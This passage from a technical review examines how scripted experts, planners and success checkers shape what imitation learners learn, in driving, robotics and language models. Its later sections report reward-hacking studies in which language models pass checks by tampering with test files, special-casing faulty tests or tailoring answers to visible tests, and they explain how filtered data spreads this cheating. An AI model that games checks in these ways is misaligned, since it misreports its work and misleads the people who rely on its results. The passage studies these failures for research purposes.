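Other changes make the expert more cautious. The original expert has the exact speed of every other car, so it can get through narrow gaps that would be dangerous for a learner estimating those speeds from images. The edited version brakes for nearby visible hazards even when it doesn't predict a collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

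The team recorded a new dataset of the same size, covering the same places, and trained the same network, TransFuser++ (TFv5 in the paper), on it. They tested it on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 km each, and on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 m. Both use CARLA's driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes a route but hits one pedestrian (a factor of 0.5) and one vehicle (0.6) scores 30.

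| Each row adds one change to the row above | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original PDM-Lite data | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| Data from the edited expert | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Route marker processed together with the scene | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three route markers instead of one | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

The figures are means and spreads over three training runs. Editing the expert raised the learner's score on Longest6 v2 by half, although both versions of the expert scored 73 on that benchmark. The gain on Bench2Drive was small. Short routes leave little time for errors to build up, while each further infraction on a long route multiplies the score by another penalty factor.

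The two experts scored equally but drove differently. The original completed 100% of its routes on Longest6 v2 and the edited one 93%, so the edited expert must have lost less of its score to infractions. The driving score can't show which balance is better, and a car can raise its score by stopping early. Zimmerlin and colleagues showed this with a simple model. If a car keeps a fraction I of its score per kilometre, its expected score after d kilometres is proportional to d · Iᵈ, which is highest at d = −1/ln I. For their network, I was about 0.43, so the best distance was 1.2 km on routes of over 10 km. They programmed the car to stop after 1.5 km. On one set of long routes, this raised the driving score from 0.96 to 5.10 without any improvement in the driving.

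It is also hard to say which edits helped the learner, because the comparison included all of them at once. A learner that copies slower driving in the dark may have fewer accidents simply because it is slower. Zimmerlin's result makes the visibility edits a plausible cause, since the expert in that project braked later and the learner still improved. The two projects moved the braking point in different directions in some situations, but both tied it more closely to something visible to the camera.

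The *LEAD* project page points out another possible benefit. With less information, the edited expert sometimes pulls into an unsafe gap, as the learner might, and then has to work its way out. The recordings therefore include recoveries, like the retries in *MolmoB0T*.

### Steering at the route marker

Better demonstrations did not fix one obvious fault. The learner receives its route as target points, map coordinates in the centre of the lane. These points were about 30 metres apart on average in the setup studied in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023), and can be up to 200 metres apart in CARLA's newer tests.

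Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of a network with target points and another with simple commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes and never strayed from them, while the one with commands completed 56% and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre. To find out why, the team forced cars out of their lane. The networks with target points then planned a path straight towards the nearest target point, which brought the car back to the centre of the lane.

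The expert's path always runs through the target points, so the networks had learned to steer toward the next one. This shortcut corrects small errors when the point is close, but when the point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner into the opposing lane.

Jaeger and colleagues blamed part of the problem on the network averaging its internal map of the scene into a single list of numbers, which lost information about where things were. They replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which can look up individual parts of the map. Route completion rose to 93%, and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding images from shifted and rotated cameras, much as Pomerleau had done for his van, cut these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre.

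Nguyen and colleagues found that TFv5 still took the shortcut, even though it already had the better decoder. If the next target point was in an adjacent lane or inside an obstacle, the car steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic. If the point was far away or in an odd position, such as behind the car on a roundabout, the model failed to plan a coherent path.

These failures occurred even in clear weather on open roads with little traffic, where visibility was good and the expert's behaviour was easy to interpret. They also persisted after the team edited the expert. Nguyen and colleagues therefore attribute them to how the network receives its route. A single point doesn't show whether the car should change lanes now or later, so heading straight for it is an easy guess. The network also received the point late, through a small module that adjusted the path after the larger part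 of the network had processed the scene. That module affected steering but not speed, so the car could turn sharply towards the point without slowing down.

Their first fix removed the module and fed in the target point alongside the scene information, which raised the score on Longest6 v2 from 34.1 to 40.7. The second fix gave the network the previous, current and next target points, and switched to a new current point sooner. This raised the score to 42.1, but the gain is smaller than the spread between training runs. The two-point gain on Bench2Drive is clearer. Zimmerlin and colleagues had earlier given TransFuser++ two target points instead of one, and its score on another set of routes fell from 85 to 82. More route information seems to help only if the network can weigh it against what is on the road.

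On Longest6 v2, editing the expert accounts for 11.5 points of the total improvement and the two fixes for 8.1. On Bench2Drive, editing the expert accounts for only 1.4 points and the fixes for 4.4. A learner can therefore learn quite different behaviour from the same demonstrations, depending on how it receives its instructions.

The script still contributed to the shortcut. PDM-Lite follows the planned route, so its recordings don't show how to return after leaving it, and the learner relied on the target points for that. After the two fixes, the learner left its route more often because it no longer steered back to the target points. An expert that sometimes drifted off the route and rejoined it safely might have reduced the need for the shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training the learner on its own mistakes, with DAgger or reinforcement learning, to close the remaining gap.

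### Rules that turned into cues

The learner's limited vision can't explain every bad habit it picks up from PDM-Lite. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a network that receives a list of nearby objects, with their true positions and speeds, instead of camera images. This removed most of the information gap between the network and its expert, and the network scored 74.7 on Longest6 v2, slightly above the expert's 73. They then altered individual scenes to find out what the network's decisions depended on.

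One test used a blocked lane with oncoming traffic, where the car should wait. When the researchers turned the stationary car by 10 to 15 degrees, the network's predicted speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming traffic was still there. PDM-Lite, the expert, sensibly never starts to turn out until the road is clear. In its successful recordings, a car at an angle can therefore nearly always go safely, and the network had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it could go.

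Other tests gave similar results:

- When the team moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the network still swerved as if the site were in its own. With the traffic cones removed, it drove at the remaining warning sign.
- PDM-Lite changes lanes along nearly the same curve every time. When the researchers placed the car closer to an obstacle, the network planned its familiar curve and would have hit the obstacle.
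- PDM-Lite passes very close to obstacles. The network copied these narrow margins with small errors and sometimes scraped the obstacle.
- After a crash, the network often kept accelerating, because the training data contained only successful driving.

Gerstenecker and colleagues changed the scenes but not the expert's relevant rules, so their results are stronger evidence of which cues the network used than of where those cues came from. Part of the cause is CARLA, whose construction sites all look much alike. The explanation for the angle is the most convincing, because it follows directly from a rule in the script. Confirming it would require retraining the network on an expert that sometimes starts to pull out, then detects a car and waits.

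### Two planners for the same task

Driving scripts differ in the information they have access to as well as in what they do. *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) came closer to changing only how the script works. Two robot arms had to turn a 60 cm-diameter cylinder by 180 degrees and bring it to a set position. The arms reach their joint limits on the way, so they have to let go and grip it again. The learner received the exact position of the object and the arms.

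Both planners used the same routine to choose each movement. It minimises ½‖q₊ − q\*‖², half the squared distance between the object's next pose q₊ (its position and orientation) and a target pose q\*, subject to the limits of the arms. They differed in the target they gave this routine and in when they changed grip.

The random-tree planner picks a random pose as a temporary target, moves the object towards that target from the nearest pose already reached, and adds the result to a tree. At random moments it tries a new grip instead. It stops when a branch reaches the goal. Engineers like this method because it finds a solution if one exists, given enough time. The greedy planner always aims at the final goal and changes grip only when a joint reaches its limit.

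To measure how consistent the demonstrations were, Zhu and colleagues used entropy:

H = −Σ p_b log_B p_b

Here B is the number of possible options and p_b is the share of cases in which the planner took option b. H is 0 if the planner always takes the same option and 1 if it takes every option equally often. For the direction of movement, the team divided the table into 5 cm squares and counted how often the object left each square in each of 16 directions. A planner that moved the object out of a square in only two directions, equally often, would score 0.25 for that square.

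The random-tree planner had higher entropy in most squares. The team also divided each demonstration into 25 stages and recorded whether the arms changed grip in each. For the random-tree planner, the entropy of this outcome stayed close to 1 most of the time, so a change of grip was about as likely as not. The planner sometimes moved the object further from the goal between grips.

The team then trained the same network on each planner's demonstrations and tested it from 100 random starting positions.

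| Number of demonstrations | Random-tree planner | Greedy planner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 99% |
| 500 | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 100% |

The network performed better when trained on 100 greedy demonstrations than on 5,000 random-tree demonstrations, even though the random-tree data covered slightly more of the possible situations. On real arms, the policy trained on 100 greedy demonstrations succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The network was a diffusion policy, which can represent several ways of doing a task but needs enough examples to learn how common each way is in each situation. The random-tree planner produced too few examples of each.

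The temporary targets may also have acted as privileged information, because the planner pushed the cylinder sideways toward a randomly drawn target that the learner never saw. The training method partly made up for this by labelling each stretch of movement with a pose that the object reached later, so a detour still counted as a good example of how to reach that pose. This was evidently not enough when there were few demonstrations.

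Zhu's result can be reconciled with the advice from *PlanT 2.0* to vary the expert's behaviour more by separating variety in the situations the expert meets from variety in how it responds. The greedy planner started from random positions across an area of 40 by 70 cm and responded to similar situations in much the same way. PDM-Lite also responds consistently, but it rarely begins a lane change from an unusual distance or angle. On this reading, a better driving script would start from more positions and keep one clear response to each. Adding random detours from the same starting position could make the data harder to learn.

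Consistent demonstrations had a drawback in Zhu's second task, in which a robotic hand with 16 joints turned a cube. Greedy search would struggle there, so the team used a planner that combines three stored rotations with a fixed set of grips. The policy succeeded in 15 of 24 real trials on each of two versions of the task. It failed most often when the cube landed in a position that the consistent demonstrations had never included.

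### Comparisons between driving experts

CARLA researchers can also choose between PDM-Lite and Think2Drive, an expert trained by reinforcement learning. Comparing learners trained on each would show whether it matters if an engineer writes the driving rules or writes a reward and lets training find the behaviour. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, do not compare the experts directly. They chose PDM-Lite because the public Think2Drive dataset has known errors in its labels.

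Their survey of published systems lists the expert that produced each system's training data. On Bench2Drive, systems trained on Think2Drive data have driving scores from 42 to 87, and those trained on PDM-Lite data have scores from 81 to 88. Zimmerlin and colleagues attributed part of their lead on this benchmark to PDM-Lite being the better driver. Yet HiP-AD, a later system trained on Think2Drive data, completed 69.1% of routes without an infraction, compared with 67.3% for theirs. The systems also differ in sensors, training labels and network design, so we can't tell from the list how much the expert contributed.

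Holtz and colleagues show how much network design can matter when the demonstrations stay the same. Their network represents its surroundings as a grid seen from above. When they cut the number of grid elements that the planning part could use from 10,000 to 375, the network's success rate rose from 36.4% to 57.4%. They suspect that the larger grid let the network memorise landmarks. A difference this large could easily hide the effect of changing the expert, or be mistaken for it.

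### What would isolate the objective

Changing either the script's method or the information it had produced large effects on the learner, even though the task's goal stayed the same. As in the navigation experiments, a poor result from scripted demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the script had a poor objective.

None of these experiments varied the objective alone. Zhu's planners had the same final goal, though the random-tree planner also used temporary goals along the way. Some of the *LEAD* edits changed the expert's objective, since slowing down in the rain gives up time for safety, but *LEAD* made them together with the limits on visibility.

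*PlanT 2.0* makes a small edit that brings the scripted expert, PDM-Lite, closer to human intent. PDM-Lite sometimes calculated that it could cross an intersection before an approaching emergency vehicle arrived. Gerstenecker and colleagues considered this undesirable, even though no collision would follow, and added rules to prevent it. The original script left out the expectation that drivers give way to emergency vehicles. The paper does not report how this edit alone affected the learner.

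A clean test would use two versions of PDM-Lite with the same information and the same controller, one of which leaves an extra metre when it overtakes a cyclist. Researchers would train identical networks on demonstrations from each version, using only straight roads, and then measure the passing distance on bends and roundabouts. If the extra metre appeared there too, the network would have learned something closer to the designer's preference, rather than just copying a manoeuvre from straight roads.

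## Automatic success checks used to select demonstrations

A designer can also influence a learner after the demonstrations have been collected, by using a success checker to choose which ones to keep. Someone has to define success for the checker, and training on the demonstrations it accepts pushes the learner towards that definition.

### Filtering as reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain the connection with a short derivation. Let R(τ) be 1 if the checker accepts a run τ and 0 if it doesn't. The learner's success rate J is the average of R over its own runs, and reinforcement learning would try to raise J directly. A designer who has only recordings from some other source can rewrite J as an average over that source's runs. If the source produces the run τ with probability μ(τ) and the learner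 produces it with probability p(τ), then

J = E[R(τ) p(τ)/μ(τ)], with τ drawn from the source

This step assumes that the source sometimes produces every run the learner might produce. For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x. Substituting p(τ)/μ(τ) for x gives

J ≥ c(1 + E₊[log p(τ)] − E₊[log μ(τ)])

Here c is the share of the source's runs that the checker accepts, and E₊ is an average over the accepted runs. Only log p(τ) depends on the learner. It is the sum of the log π(a|s) terms from behavioural cloning, plus environment terms that training can't change. Cloning the accepted runs therefore maximises a lower bound on the learner's expected success under that checker. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof line by line.

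Qin and Springenberg illustrate the result with two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right one always does. A source that picks between them at random succeeds 75% of the time. Its accepted runs use the right lever twice as often as the left, so a policy cloned from those runs pulls the right lever two thirds of the time. The table also lists the value of the lower bound for three policies.

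| Policy | Chance of pulling the right lever | Success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Clone of the accepted runs | 2/3 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Best policy | 1 | 1.00 | −∞ |

The bound equals the success rate when the learner matches the source, and it becomes looser as the two diverge. For the best policy the bound is minus infinity, and therefore useless, because that policy gives zero probability to the accepted runs that used the left lever. Filtering once therefore improves on the source but stops well short of the best policy. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe the same trade-off for language models, where discarding failures keeps training stable but also keeps the learner close to its source until somebody collects new data.

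Some training methods for language models repeat the cycle, each time collecting new answers from the model itself. In the lever example, each round doubles the odds of pulling the right lever, so after five rounds the learner pulls it 97% of the time. Repeated filtering can come close to full reinforcement learning with the checker's output as the reward.

The same arithmetic applies when the checker leaves out something people care about. Suppose half of the tea robot's demonstrations use a slow walk, which never spills the tea but misses the checker's time limit half the time. The other half use a fast walk, which always arrives in time but always spills. If the checker tests only whether the cup reaches the side table in time, keeping only the demonstrations that pass raises the share with spills from half to two thirds.

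This effect is stronger when the filter rejects a larger share of the runs. Accepting a share c of the runs changes the distribution of the data by log₂(1/c) bits per run, measured by relative entropy (the average log ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones). The change is 3.6 bits for the gear-assembly task on which MimicGen kept 8.2% of its attempts, and 0.03 bits for a script that succeeds 98% of the time.

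### The same filter on human demonstrations

The derivation does not depend on who produced the runs, and Qin and Springenberg mention a human demonstrator as one possible source. Engineers do filter human demonstrations. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and list filtering and reweighting demonstrations among the main uses of these methods. People can do the scoring, but written rules take much less work. The survey finds that the easier a verdict is to obtain, the less one can generally learn about the task from a high score. A written rule is reliable only where its assumptions fit the task.

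A filter on human demonstrations can only remove recordings, so it doesn't erase the demonstrator's unstated preferences. If deliveries that go round the rug pass as often as those that cross it, their share of the data stays the same. If one detour in five runs out of time while every direct crossing passes, an owner who went round the rug in 95% of her deliveries would still do so in 94% of the accepted ones. A flawed checker distorts the data only to the extent that its errors correlate with something people care about.

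Designers typically debug a scripted expert until it passes the success check, so the script and the check tend to leave out the same things. When a human operator provides the demonstrations, the check may be the only hand-written part of the process.

### An audit of robot success checkers

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits the checkers of three simulated benchmarks for robot arms. It calls a run a phantom success if the checker accepts it but the robot didn't fulfil the instruction, and a silent failure if the checker rejects it but the robot did. In one task the robot has to shake a bottle, but the checker accepts lifting it 3 cm without shaking it. In another the robot has to pick up two bottles, but the checker also requires them to be at the centre of the table, which the instruction doesn't mention.

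The audit used a language model to search for such cases. The model first described what the instruction required and, separately, what the code accepted. It then proposed up to four situations per task in which the two might differ, and wrote short programs to produce them in the simulator. A second model, which did not see the code, judged from pictures of the result whether the robot had done the task. Song and colleagues counted a defect only if the pictures clearly showed the mismatch, the original checker gave the wrong verdict, and the situation could arise under the simulator's physics.

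The search covered 142 tasks and produced 568 proposals. In 183 cases the checker gave the verdict the model had predicted. The visual review rejected about two thirds of these, often because the situation was physically impossible. After removing duplicates, the team had 61 defects in 49 tasks, about a third of the total, and two human annotators confirmed every defect.

| | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Total |
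|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a defect | 25 | 13 | 11 | 49 |
| Phantom successes | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 |
| Silent failures | 11 | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| All defects | 31 | 18 | 12 | 61 |

The most common cause, with 17 defects, was a missing condition, such as a requirement that the bottle be shaken. Another 16 came from indirect measurements. RoboTwin's checkers read the last command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. In one test, the checker recorded a computer mouse as placed on a stand while the closed gripper was still holding it 21 cm above the stand. In another, a cup stood on its coaster and the arm had moved away, but the checker reported failure because the open command had stopped at 0.7, below the threshold of 0.8.

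Unstated requirements caused 15 defects. For example, one checker rejects a figure 8 that the robot has turned upside down, although it looks the same. Loose geometric tests caused ten more, such as one that counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside it. The remaining three came from checking too early. In one case, a stack of blocks passed and began to fall within 60 milliseconds.

Some of these errors matter less than they appear to. Ten of the RoboTwin defects were successes recorded while the gripper still held the object. When Song and colleagues let those runs continue, the object ended up in the right place every time. But the checker would also record a success for a policy that never let go of the object.

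### Effects on policies and on training data

Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and scored the same runs by released policies with both the original and repaired versions. The results differed on up to 9.1% of a policy's runs, but the policy rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks. With the repaired checkers, scores fell by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points for all five policies tested on RoboTwin and rose for all six tested on RoboDojo. The RoboDojo and RoboCasa365 tests used only tasks with a known defect, so they overstate the effect on those benchmarks as a whole.

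The changes were much larger on individual tasks. On a bell-pressing task, the policy X-VLA succeeded 95% of the time under the original checker and 20% under the repaired one. The repaired checker rejected all of π0.5's successes on that task because the gripper always stopped above the bell.

Song and colleagues did not train a policy on demonstrations chosen by the repaired checkers, so the audit doesn't measure how these defects affect learning. It does suggest that scripted demonstrations are less at risk than other training data. The repaired checkers accepted 1,233 runs by the benchmarks' own scripted experts. Those scripts carry out the whole task as the designers intended, so a checker that would also accept half the task does little harm when it filters their output.

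For the learned policy π0.5, by contrast, 10.2% of the RoboTwin runs that the original checkers accepted failed under the repaired ones. A team that used the original checkers to select π0.5's runs for further training would include about one failed run in ten. Reinforcement learning that used those checkers as its reward would also reward such failures.

Success checks that silently reject good demonstrations probably affect human data more than scripted data. One RoboTwin checker rejected a policy's correct placement of a stapler on its mat because the stapler was turned by 5 degrees. The scripted expert meets this alignment requirement by design, but an operator who knows only the instruction might not. The check would then discard her good demonstration, making the remaining human data more like the script's.

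### A drawer that pushes the dishes aside

Comparing a checker with its instruction can't reveal everything people would object to. Kingetsu and colleagues found an example in one of LIBERO-PRO's altered tasks, where the instruction is to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet instead of the middle one. The other objects aren't moved, so a plate and a bowl are in the drawer's path. Opening the drawer pushes them about 9 and 15 cm in all 50 starting arrangements, and the checker still counts the run as a success.

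This is not a phantom success under the audit's definitions, because the robot was told to open the drawer and the drawer is open. Most people would still want the robot to move the dishes first, especially if the bowl were full. An operator might move them without being told, but a script would do so only if its designer had thought of it.

Kingetsu and colleagues left this task out, which is reasonable for a benchmark because the change was supposed to affect only the goal and the instruction. If they had kept it, the same checker would have selected the demonstrations, rewarded the learner and scored the final policy, and none of these steps would have penalised the robot for pushing the dishes.

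### Checks written by a coding agent

In *RoMA* (Hu, Diao and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra wrote 5,000 simulated environments for robot arms, each with its own success check. *RoMA* uses each check to accept or reject the environment, filter the demonstrations and supply the reward for reinforcement learning, so an error in the check could affect all three stages.

The agent also produced the demonstrations, using the same camera images and commands as the learner. Only the success check used the objects' true positions, so this avoids the information gap that hurt the clones of shortest-path planners. The filter kept 6,835 successful runs, which the team used to fine-tune a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model.

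Before accepting an environment, the system tested whether the environment's success check rejected the starting scene, accepted a finished scene that the agent had built, and rejected near misses, such as swapping only one of two objects. Of the measurement reports, 12.9% showed a check failing one of these tests, and the agent revised 20.1% of the environments after such a report. At acceptance, the checks for 99.9% of the environments passed all the tests that applied to them, though 13.9% of the environments had no near misses to test.

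These figures show how often a capable model writes a faulty check before an acceptable one, but not how many faults remain. The same agent wrote the instruction, the check, the finished scene and the near misses, so all four could omit a requirement it overlooked. The tests also include only one finished scene, so they can miss a check that rejects other valid ways of doing the task. Song and colleagues recommend testing both incomplete runs and valid alternatives. The checks in *RoMA* avoid some of the errors found in the audit because they test for physical contact, the release of the gripper and whether objects have come to rest.

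Results on other benchmarks suggest that most of the checks measured something useful. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of training environments from 100 to 5,000, success rose from 11.1% to 56.1% on LIBERO-PRO, whose tasks and checks come from other researchers. Reinforcement learning contributed little of this gain, raising success on LIBERO-PRO only from 53.3% to 56.1%. It raised success more in the generated environments, from 47.1% to 62.6%. Some of that larger gain may reflect the details of the generated checks, but it could equally come from practice on familiar kinds of scenes. Hu and colleagues did not train a version on the unrevised checks, so their results do not show how much the faults mattered.

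### Countdown-Code

The clearest evidence that a filter's mistakes can spread to a learner comes from language models. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task based on an arithmetic game in which a model must combine a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and the file that tests the answer, so it can pass the test by solving the problem or by tampering with the files.

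This design gives every answer two scores. The visible score is 1 if the test passes, and the true score is 1 if the arithmetic is correct for the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues define cheating as a visible score of 1 with a true score of 0. The true score is exact and takes little computation, which is rarely the case for robot tasks or larger programming projects.

They collected about 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. They didn't ask the model to cheat, but they told it in the prompt that only passing answers would earn a reward. It sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2% of the accepted answers (roughly 190) were cheats.

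The filter gave these examples more influence than one would expect from their number. It removed honest attempts that found no solution, because they failed the test, so every remaining example in which o4-mini had failed to solve the problem was an example of cheating. Cheating was therefore the only behavior a student model could copy when it was stuck.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the accepted answers. They then ran reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems, with a reward based mainly on passing the test and partly on formatting. For comparison, they also ran reinforcement learning on the same eight models without fine-tuning them first.

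Only two of the eight original models learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B was not one of them, but after fine-tuning on the filtered answers it cheated in 96.3% of cases when it always picked its most probable next token, and in 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. Qwen3-8B changed in much the same way. In both models, correct solutions became rarer as cheating spread, so cheating was replacing real problem-solving.

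As a control, the team removed the cheating answers from the data and repeated the same training on Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems. The reward and its loophole were unchanged, so fine-tuning on a small number of bad demonstrations determined whether the model learned to earn the reward by cheating or by solving the problems.

Inspecting the fine-tuned model would probably not have revealed the problem, because cheating was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning. It began rising sharply within about 100 training steps. Cheating was rare in the demonstrations, so the cloned model rarely cheated, but reinforcement learning then made cheating common because it earned the reward.

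### How many bad examples it took

Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after fine-tuning on the same data, and the cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain why these models cheated less, but they did not test this.

The team built datasets of 2,000 answers each, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating, to test whether smaller models had just seen too few examples of cheating. They replaced honest answers with cheating ones, which kept the dataset size and the amount of training the same. All three models tested began cheating later with 5% than with the higher shares.

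| Model | Cheating rate with 5% bad examples | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |

Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on roughly 190 cheating answers among 15,599, but reached about 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. The share of cheating answers seems to have mattered more than their number, although the larger dataset also gave the model far more honest answers to train on.

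The results for Qwen2.5-3B are harder to interpret. It was one of the two models that learned to cheat without any fine-tuning, with a cheating rate of about 60%. After fine-tuning on data with 5% bad examples, its rate was only 19%, so the honest answers in the data may have reduced its cheating. A group with entirely clean data would have helped to separate the effect of the honest answers from that of the bad examples, but the dose test had none.

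### What passed from teacher to student

The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B also seems to have learned o4-mini's method of cheating. It almost always interfered with the test, as o4-mini had done in its cheating answers. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, left the test unchanged and changed the problem into one it could solve. The two models differ in size as well as training, so this comparison is only suggestive evidence that the demonstrations determined the method.

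Khalifa and colleagues also tested the students on ordinary programming problems, showing them only a few of the tests. Another language model judged whether each answer that passed the visible tests was a real attempt, and its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators. On HumanEval, a standard set of short problems, the share of passing answers judged to be cheating rose over the two stages of training from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The rates were lower on harder problems, at 10% to 14%.

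On these problems the models mostly tailored their answers to the visible tests rather than changing the tests. They had therefore learned something broader than the trick in the demonstrations. They mostly used the copied method on the original task, but on new tasks they found other ways to pass without doing the work.

The team tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, all of which brought cheating below 20%. Instructions not to tamper with the test also damaged honest performance, and the stricter version reduced correct answers to zero. Subtracting part of the reward when cheating was detected worked better, lowering the cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Removing the bad examples before fine-tuning gave the highest rate of correct solutions.

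That last remedy needs a more accurate check than the one that let the examples through. In *Countdown-Code* the better check is a line of arithmetic, but no such formula exists for checking whether a cup of tea was delivered well. A person can watch the recordings instead, which Wan and colleagues describe as costly but closest to the intended task. She doesn't have to watch them all to discover a problem. If 1.2% of the accepted runs are bad and she can recognise them, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 250.

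## Language models trained on demonstrations written by other models

In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating answers from the training data, which kept cheating near zero. Removing such answers is enough only if the student picks up the teacher's aim solely from answers that openly pursue it. In some other experiments on language models, a student took on part of its teacher's aim from answers that looked clean.

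### How a prompt resembles a script

Engineers often direct a language model with a system prompt, a passage of instructions that comes before the user's question. In context distillation, they give a teacher model a system prompt, record its answers to many questions as demonstrations, and fine-tune a student model on the questions and answers without the prompt. If this works, the student behaves as though it had the prompt.

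The teacher's prompt has much the same role as a planner's objective. Someone wrote it, it influences the demonstrations, and the learner never sees it. A teacher can also get its aim from fine-tuning, which makes it more like a trained expert.

In principle, the teacher's answers can reveal its prompt, as Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Let p(y|x,s) be the probability that a model gives answer y to question x under system prompt s, and let s\* be the prompt the teacher had. If someone tries to explain the teacher's answers with some other prompt s, the average loss is

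E[−log p(y|x,s)] = constant + E[D(s\*,s)]

Here D(s\*,s) is the relative entropy between the answers that the two prompts produce. It is never negative and is zero when s is the true prompt, so no other prompt can explain the answers better, and under mild conditions every other prompt explains them worse. The questions don't have to be about the prompt's subject, as long as the prompt shifts the answers at all.

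The same reasoning applies to a planner. Its recordings fit the true script at least as well as they fit any other script, but other scripts often fit equally well. The proof also assumes an unlimited number of unfiltered answers.

The comparison with scripted planners has limits. Unlike a planner, which carries out its formula exactly, a language model interprets its prompt and may not comply. Its demonstrations often contain written reasoning as well as actions, and that reasoning can include an explicit statement of the aim, whereas a planner records only movements. The teacher model's answers also depend on its pretraining, so the information limit on scripts is looser here. The teacher and student are often copies of the same network, which is never true of a planner and its learner.

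### Cheating learned from honest answers

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, three researchers who post on the forum LessWrong, tested what happens when a filter removes every cheating answer. The task was to write short functions, and each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three integers, but a test expected 20 for 10, 20 and 0. A correct function fails that test. A function can pass it only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating.

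The teacher was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its system prompt instructed it to pass the tests, even if this meant special-casing, or get no reward. The model cheated 28% of the time, according to a language model judge. The team drew ten answers to each problem and kept one honest answer at random, dropping any problem that had none. They then searched the remaining answers by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

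The team fine-tuned two students from GPT-4o-mini itself on these examples, one with the teacher's system prompt included in each example and one without it. Both then solved new problems of the same kind.

Both students learned from the same honest answers, but the one that saw the prompt during training cheated less than the original model, while the one that trained without it cheated significantly more. The student that trained without the prompt cheated nearly as often as a student trained entirely on cheating answers with the prompt left in. The student trained on cheating answers with the prompt taken out cheated most often.

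The reasoning before each answer may explain this. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In the example with three integers, the teacher considered adding a condition to get round the faulty test before it wrote a correct function. Such a passage shows a model declining to cheat when told to, but once the prompt is removed, it shows a model that thinks about getting round tests when nobody has mentioned it.

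The team also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers without the prompt. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both cheated a lot to begin with. But in all of these models, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it. The honest answers probably lower the rate while the reasoning raises it, so the result depends on the model's initial tendency to cheat. A model that already thinks about cheating learns little from the reasoning and more from the honest answers.

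### Objections to the experiment

Readers of the post questioned how clean the data were. One asked for a random sample of the reasoning, and the team judged two of ten passages suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. The team accepted that a person reading the data could see that they were related to cheating. One member predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

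Several readers wanted a student trained on the finished functions alone, without the reasoning. One guessed that the increase in cheating would then mostly disappear. The team agreed the test would be valuable but had not run it, so the experiment can't show whether the functions themselves pass anything on to the student.

Another reader thought the filter might be causing the effect. If it discards the problems on which a model would naturally cheat, the remaining data show a model thinking about cheating where it has the least reason to. The reader expected that keeping one honest answer per problem would at least halve the effect in the other models. The team replied that the reported effect came from data already selected this way. When a reader suspected that the judge had missed some cheats, the team answered that it had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the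 student picked one of two functions and no judge was needed.

Another objection was that the student trained on cheating answers, used for comparison, had the system prompt in its training data, so it may have learned to cheat only when told to. This criticism is fair, and it weakens the claim that honest answers did nearly as much harm as cheating ones. It doesn't affect the main result, which compares two students trained on the same answers.

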